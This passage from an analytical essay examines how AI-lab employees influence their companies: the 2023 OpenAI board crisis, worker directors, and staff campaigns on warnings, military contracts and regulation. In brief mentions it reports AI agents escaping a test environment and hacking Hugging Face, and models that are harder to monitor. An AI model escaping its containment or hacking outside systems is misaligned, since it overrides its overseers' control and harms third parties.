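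Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026)). WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

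### Why almost everyone signed

Money is the most obvious explanation for the letter. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that OpenAI was in the final stages of a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark). If current employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. On the day of the letter, Fortune (2023) wrote that the buyers had not yet sent the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The deal resumed as soon as he returned, although Gulf News later reported that the crisis had delayed it.

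Microsoft's offer complicates this explanation. Nadella confirmed in testimony that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. That comes to more than $32 million per employee, so they might not have lost much by moving. But the letter mentions only an assurance of jobs, and many signers may not have known what Microsoft would pay. Sutskever testified that, on the day after the dismissal, he was not worried about his own equity.

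Some people acted out of loyalty to Altman. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Altman and Brockman may have encouraged them. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

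Many employees were also angry that nobody had explained the decision. Their letter complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests. Nadella also testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News. But a lack of information cannot explain why Murati signed, since she had supplied much of the evidence herself. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she later testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things.

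Fear for the company is a better explanation for people like her. Sutskever testified that he voted to dismiss Altman because of long-standing concerns about his truthfulness and management style, but later supported his return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). One of Toner's remarks probably made this fear worse. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff letter quoted a version of her remark.

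Some employees signed the letter under pressure from colleagues, though nobody knows how many. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, described such pressure. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a large share of those who refused to sign had left within six months. They may have felt unwelcome or disliked the company's direction all along. Staff also pressed Sutskever, a board member, to change sides during the weekend.

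The letter also accused the directors of having "undermined our mission". That is weak evidence of what the signers believed, since anyone trying to persuade a charity's board would appeal to its mission. Jan Leike's behaviour is better evidence. He jointly led OpenAI's research on keeping very capable AI under control, and said publicly that week that the board should resign. Six months later he left, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Indifference to safety therefore cannot explain why he, at least, wanted the board to go.

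It is impossible to say how much each motive contributed. Altman's return would rescue the share sale, keep the team together and end the uncertainty, so employees with different motives had reason to sign. Only 23 people did not sign, too few to compare groups such as employees with many shares and employees with none. The letter also combined several demands, so the 97% figure does not measure how many employees trusted Altman. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected to the terms, while a signer might have wanted new directors and still had doubts about Altman.

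### Why the threat to leave worked

Software companies can usually replace employees one at a time, but OpenAI could not have replaced most of its staff at once. Microsoft owned most of the computers OpenAI used and had a licence to use its models. If the researchers had left, the board would have controlled only the company's name, some contracts, and models that nobody remained to improve.

Employees, however, normally find it hard to leave together. Someone who resigns while everyone else stays loses their colleagues and unvested equity and changes little. Suppose an employee values staying at 100 if most colleagues stay and at 10 if most leave, because the company then collapses. If a scattered job search is worth 30, they will leave only if they put the chance of a mass departure above 78%. If a rival offers to hire the whole team, so that leaving is worth 80, a chance of just over 22%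 is enough. (The threshold is where the value of leaving equals 100 − 90*q*, with *q* the chance that most colleagues leave.)

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Microsoft's offer mattered so much. Microsoft promised the employees jobs with the same colleagues and the same boss. Each employee could then see from the letter how many others were ready to leave, and every new signature made a mass departure more likely. Signers risked little, since they wrote only that they "may" resign. The board gave way first, so it never found out how many would have resigned.

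Microsoft had its own reasons to help. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to join a competitor. Other companies were already trying to recruit them, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match their salaries. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's directors also spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately.

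A threat to destroy a company is weaker against directors who would accept its destruction, as Toner apparently would have in some circumstances. But the departing staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary company not controlled by a charity. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have thought that worse than Altman's return.

In OpenAI's early years, employees also used the threat of quitting to stop a reckless plan. Executives had discussed making rival world powers compete to fund the company, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about leaving. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy, thought that losing staff had mattered more to Altman than the danger of a war between great powers.

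### The same decision with worker directors

Suppose worker directors had joined OpenAI's six existing directors, four of whom still wanted to dismiss Altman while he and Brockman were opposed. Worker directors would have held three of nine seats if given a third of the board, or six of 12 if given half. The outcome would also have depended on whether Altman and Brockman could vote. German law would have kept them off the supervisory board because they were executives, so worker directors would have held two of six seats or four of eight.

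| Rule | If Altman and Brockman vote | If they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No worker directors | Dismissed, 4 to 2 | Dismissed, 4 to 0 |
| One third | Dismissed if at least 1 of 3 worker directors agrees | Dismissed even if both worker directors object |
| Half, with the chair's casting vote | Dismissed if at least 3 of 6 agree | Dismissed even if all 4 object |
| Dual majority | Dismissed if at least 4 of 6 agree | Dismissed if at least 3 of 4 agree |

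Even three worker directors could have saved Altman's job if he and Brockman had voted, because the non-worker directors were divided. Under parity, Brockman would have held the casting vote as chair, so a tie would have kept Altman in office. If both men had been excluded from the vote, the workers' side could have blocked the dismissal only on the dual-majority board, where each side must approve a major decision.

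The German procedure might still have slowed the dismissal. On the board of eight, a dismissal would have needed six votes in the first round, so the four directors would have had to win over two worker directors. If they had failed, the search for a compromise could have delayed the decision by up to a month. The four would have had to present their evidence to people who knew the company from the inside. But Altman would also have had time to organise resistance, which Sutskever wanted to avoid.

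Nobody knows how worker directors would have voted. The staff letter suggests that most would have opposed the dismissal, but employees signed it after Microsoft's offer and three days of confusion. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. Worker directors would also have seen his memo, which the signers had not seen.

Employees could probably have given the board some facts much earlier. Many must have known about ChatGPT before its launch, and any of them could have mentioned it at a board meeting. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all worked at OpenAI and sat on its board, and the launch still surprised Toner and McCauley, so having an employee on the board is evidently not enough. A worker director whom the chief executive could not dismiss might have spoken up sooner than Sutskever, who waited at least a year for the right moment.

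Worker directors could also have asked for firmer evidence and for a proper explanation to staff. A worker director who knew the colleagues named in the memo might have thought to ask them what had happened. Once the board had announced its decision, worker directors who supported it could have told staff that they found the evidence convincing, even if they had to keep the details secret. Employees might have believed them more readily than they believed Toner and McCauley, whom most hardly knew.

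A worker director who voted for the dismissal would have come under heavy pressure afterwards. Sutskever changed sides within three days, even though he did not depend on his colleagues' votes to keep his seat. In Germany, staff can recall a worker director with three quarters of the votes cast, and 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter. Worker board seats also would not have stopped Microsoft from making its offer. Unless worker directors had blocked the dismissal beforehand, employees could still have threatened to leave.

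### A failed safety check or a failure to consult

On one reading, staff destroyed a safety check the first time anyone seriously used it. OpenAI had put a charity in charge so that its directors could act against commercial pressure, and McCauley testified that she had thought it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The directors who dismissed Altman believed he was evading their oversight. Employees with shares to sell joined investors in bringing him back, and Microsoft helped vet the new directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

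WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not cause the dismissal only partly weakens this interpretation. The directors' complaint could matter even if they had not found a dangerous model, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive has no way to tell whether a model has passed its safety tests. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". On this view, giving the same employees board seats would have made the check even weaker.

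The other interpretation is that the directors caused the revolt by leaving the staff out. They told 770 people that their chief executive had gone, with one sentence of explanation. They had not spoken to most of the employees whose experiences they relied on, and they misjudged how the rest would react. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees, and people who hear from only one side tend to believe it.

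Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence and signed anyway, which counts against this view. But they signed on Monday, when the company already seemed close to collapse, so their signatures do not show how informed employees would have reacted on Friday. If the board had persuaded even a few hundred people to stay, their colleagues would have had less reason to expect a mass departure, and Microsoft could not have hired the whole company. But the memo might not have persuaded that many, because most of its evidence came from one executive and nobody had checked it.

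## What staff of AI developers have pressed for since 2024

In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff acted together to reverse a board decision. In later campaigns, staff at AI developers have mostly asked for more caution, and much smaller shares of the workforce have taken part. These later campaigns are the best available evidence of how staff might use a vote, although they show only what the participants wanted.

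### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published "A Right to Warn", the open letter that Ferreras later quoted. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill, and New York Post (2024) counted 11 current or former OpenAI employees among the 13. Only four of the 11 still worked there, and all four were anonymous. OpenAI then had about 1,000 employees (Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*), so the four were less than half a percent of its staff.

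The signers wanted developers to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to tolerate open criticism by staff. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until that existed, they argued, companies should not punish employees who made confidential information about risks public. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes them as saying that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, because it mainly protects people who report something illegal and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

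The signers had little leverage beyond publicity and the endorsement of three prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board and a Safety and Security Committee. It also said it had to prevent disclosures about its technology that might help rival countries.

Shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. A California law in force since January 2026 partly meets the signers' other demands by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for their reports and pass the reports to the company's directors every quarter. The law protects only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who came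 across a failed test by accident might not be covered.

### Military work at Google and OpenAI

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, Time magazine reported. In February 2025, Google instead deleted a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles.

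The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 British employees were seeking to join a trade union, the Communication Workers Union. They objected to the deletion of the pledge and to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

A union is poorly suited to this purpose. When the law compels a British employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A lawful strike must also be mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work, so employees who walked out purely because they objected to a customer would risk a court order. Their legal position would be stronger if they demanded a right to refuse to work on military projects, but Google could then give the work to somebody else.

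In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies' leaders to hold to the same limits on military use of AI as Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers accused officials of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

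This diagnosis was sensible, because a developer that refuses a contract alone loses the money without preventing the use if a rival takes the work. If all developers refuse, each gives up less of an advantage and the refusal has some effect. But the signers could not commit their employers to refusing together, and at the end of February OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included limits on surveillance and weapons.

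Anthropic's own researchers may have had more influence on the dispute than the letter did. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic could not easily replace them, whereas the letter's several hundred signers included less than 1% of Google's workforce.

### Pacing the Frontier

By far the largest of these campaigns began on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement, employees of several AI developers warn that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that research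 deliberately, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. Three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees. That was 13% of the company's staff if it still had 3,000 employees, but the true share was probably lower because the company had kept growing.

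Many of the signers were managers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement, so their staff took little risk in signing it. Meta's staff were in a different position. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection the same day, although his chief scientist had signed. Huxiu also cites critics who suspected the leading companies of using regulation to change the terms of a competition they were no longer winning.

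The signers have not obtained the international effort they asked for. In September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). An auditor may find a reason to slow down, but someone else would still have to make every developer slow down.

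In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. According to Curi, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Doing so took more courage than signing a statement that the chief executive had also signed. But Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and the support of a few does not show what the rest thought.

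### How Greg Brockman came to drop a $25 million gift

OpenAI's staff had a more specific target, Greg Brockman, the company's president. He and his wife, Anna, were major donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as quoted by Rozen. It said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million.

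Employees criticised Greg Brockman's gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The company first responded by separating its own money from that of Brockman, its president. When Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not fund such groups. He explained to CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

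This did not satisfy the critics, and at a meeting in May 2026 employees pressed Lehane about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI describes the Brockmans' support as personal, says that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and criticises political groups that disguise whom they represent.

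Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. He said he had been thinking about how to "turn the ship" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He and his wife had given $25 million and had no plans to give more "at this time".

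Some employees also spent their own money against him. Leading the Future was campaigning against Alex Bores, a New York politician who had written a state bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. The biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). Bores lost his primary in June. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future, but this was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given.

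The public learned of Brockman's decision only on 30 September, from The New York Times. Lovely's headline credits the employees, while the Guardrails Alliance attributed the change to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman himself had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. His complaint about distraction is compatible with the staff's explanation, because the gift would hardly have distracted them if they had not minded it.

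Brockman told staff of his decision before employees announced their $200,000, before the Hugging Face incident and before OpenAI began campaigning for national safety rules in September, so none of these events can explain it. But Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, and he had already let that date pass before the meeting in May, so staff criticism probably strengthened doubts he already had.

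Two reports in late October concern the earlier donations, so they are not evidence that he had changed his mind again. The $25 million in Rozen's article of 21 October is the 2025 gift, and the article mentions the abandoned pledge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, describes the group as largely funded by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. This also refers to past donations.

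The group still had money to spend after losing the second payment. It reported $34 million in cash that October and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny. The staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's own policy. Over the same months, the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, an auditing bill in California. It also called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

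Researchers told Curi they had helped bring this about, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that they had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Public opinion had also turned against AI, which gave executives a reason to accept regulation and try to shape it. All of this pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so nobody can say how much the staff added.

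### Three dismissals in the same week

On 1 October, the day after the report about Brockman, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had worked on the arguments and evidence for a model's safety, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement used.

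OpenAI said it dismissed the employees because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to the investigation (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The three dispute this. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says she was given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive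 within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking a story about a new kind of model that is harder to monitor. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such models. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Without OpenAI's evidence, an outsider cannot tell who is right. A company with valuable and dangerous secrets needs rules about them, and working on safety does not excuse breaking them. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff, because nobody else knows exactly what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

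They addressed their letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. A worker director could have asked the company for the evidence before or after the dismissals and, if it was sound, told staff so. A worker director might have done much the same after Altman's dismissal.

### How staff might vote on a release

People who feel strongly are more likely to sign a letter than people who do not, so a list of signers says little about everyone else. The share of staff taking part has also been small in every campaign since 2024:

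| Demand | Participants | Share of workforce | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to warn the public (2024) | 13, including 4 then at OpenAI | Under 0.5% of OpenAI | Each developer |
| An end to military contracts (2024) | Nearly 200 | About 5% of Google DeepMind | Google alone |
| A union at DeepMind (2025) | About 300 | About 15% of its British staff | Google alone |
| Limits on military use (2026) | Hundreds | Under 1% of Google and OpenAI together | Google and OpenAI |
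| Tools to pace AI (2026) | 394 at OpenAI, over 1,300 in all | 13% of OpenAI or less | Governments, for all developers |

Employees who did not sign do not necessarily disagree with those who did. Some never saw the letter, feared for their jobs or dislike petitions. Suppose OpenAI has 3,000 employees and all 394 signers of the July statement would vote to delay a dangerous model. A majority is 1,501, so the delay would need another 1,107 votes, or about 42% of the 2,606 employees who did not sign. That is possible, but the signature count does not show how likely it is.

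The signers would not necessarily vote for delay. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who believes this can consistently sign the statement and vote for their own company's release, because a government rule would bind rivals too.

None of the five campaigns asked an employer to hold back a particular model. The DeepMind letter came closest, since it asked Google to give up revenue that competitors could take. Only about one employee in 20 signed it. The costlier demand may have discouraged people from signing, but the comparison with the 2026 statement is rough because the letter circulated within a single company and concerned a different subject.

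There is better evidence that some staff accept personal losses. Coxon gave up his job. The OpenAI employees who donated to a campaign for regulation were supporting rules that could delay their employer's products and lower the value of their own shares. But there were few of them, and the $200,000 they gave in total is small compared with OpenAI's equity pay.

Anthropic's staff and management mostly seem to agree about regulation. Pho and Waldron found that employees' donations went the same way as their chief executive's, so a worker director elected by staff might seldom oppose management on policy. Coxon's resignation, however, concerned the company's own practices, on which staff may be more divided.

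No published ballot or survey appears to have asked the whole workforce of a frontier AI developer whether it should delay a model. A useful survey would not be difficult to run. An anonymous poll of 400 randomly chosen employees would measure support among all staff to within about five percentage points if nearly all 400 answered. That would be more informative than 1,300 signatures. The question would have to specify a sacrifice, such as a three-month delay to the company's next model while its rivals carried on. It should also describe a test result, because a worker director would vote on a specific danger.

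### Informal leverage and board seats compared

Employees now have influence mostly when their company cannot replace them. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers whose skills are so scarce that executives must consider their views, and quotes an OpenAI investor who says chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep them. A recruiter or an office manager who threatened to resign over a model release would get little attention. Elections for a board seat would give recruiters and office managers the same vote as a famous scientist.

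Researchers who want fewer tests and more computing power can also gain influence by threatening to join a competitor, just as cautious researchers can.

A board seat has a narrower reach than petitions and resignations, which can address anything an employer does, including its lobbying and its choice of customers. Brockman donated his own money, so no director could have vetoed the donation, and a German supervisory board would have had no say in it either. His colleagues could still make it embarrassing, and they did not have to wait for a quarterly meeting to do so.

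Informal pressure also puts individual employees at risk. The anonymous signers of 2024 said they feared retaliation. Nearly a quarter of those who signed the 2026 statement on its first day withheld their names, even though two of the largest employers supported the statement. A worker director holds a formal position and has a recognised reason to ask awkward questions, although in the United States their ordinary job would still be at risk.

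Researchers who can train frontier models may not stay scarce. If many more people learn to do it, a developer will be able to replace those who leave. AI could make them replaceable sooner, and the July statement predicts that it will take over much of the research. When people do four fifths of a company's research, the company loses 8% of its research output if a tenth of its researchers resign and they are as productive as the average. When people do only one fifth, the same resignations reduce output by 2%, which managers may accept.

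Even if most researchers became easier to replace, the few people who direct and check the AI systems could become harder to replace for a while. That would leave informal leverage with even fewer people. A board seat would still carry a vote no matter how little the company needed its staff, which is a strong reason for staff to obtain one while they still have bargaining power.

Automation could also weaken workers' board representation if the law ties it to the size of the workforce. Under the German thresholds, workers' share of the seats would fall from half to a third if a developer shrank from 2,500 employees to 1,500. Below 500 employees, there would normally be no worker directors, however powerful the developer's models. A company could avoid this by fixing the number of worker seats in its charter, but the employees electing those directors might still be a few hundred people with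 very large shareholdings.

Public letters have shown outsiders that employees are worried but have revealed very little about particular models, because the signers have to keep their employers' secrets. A worker director could see the test results but might lack the votes to act on them, and would be bound to secrecy, so could not share them with colleagues who might be willing to resign over them. Those colleagues may therefore not know when to threaten to leave.

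A director could partly bridge this gap by resigning. This would alert staff to a serious problem without disclosing what it was, and they could then put pressure on the company themselves. It would work only if they trusted the director's judgement and knew that safety was the reason. It would also leave the workers' seat empty just when the board was deciding what to do.
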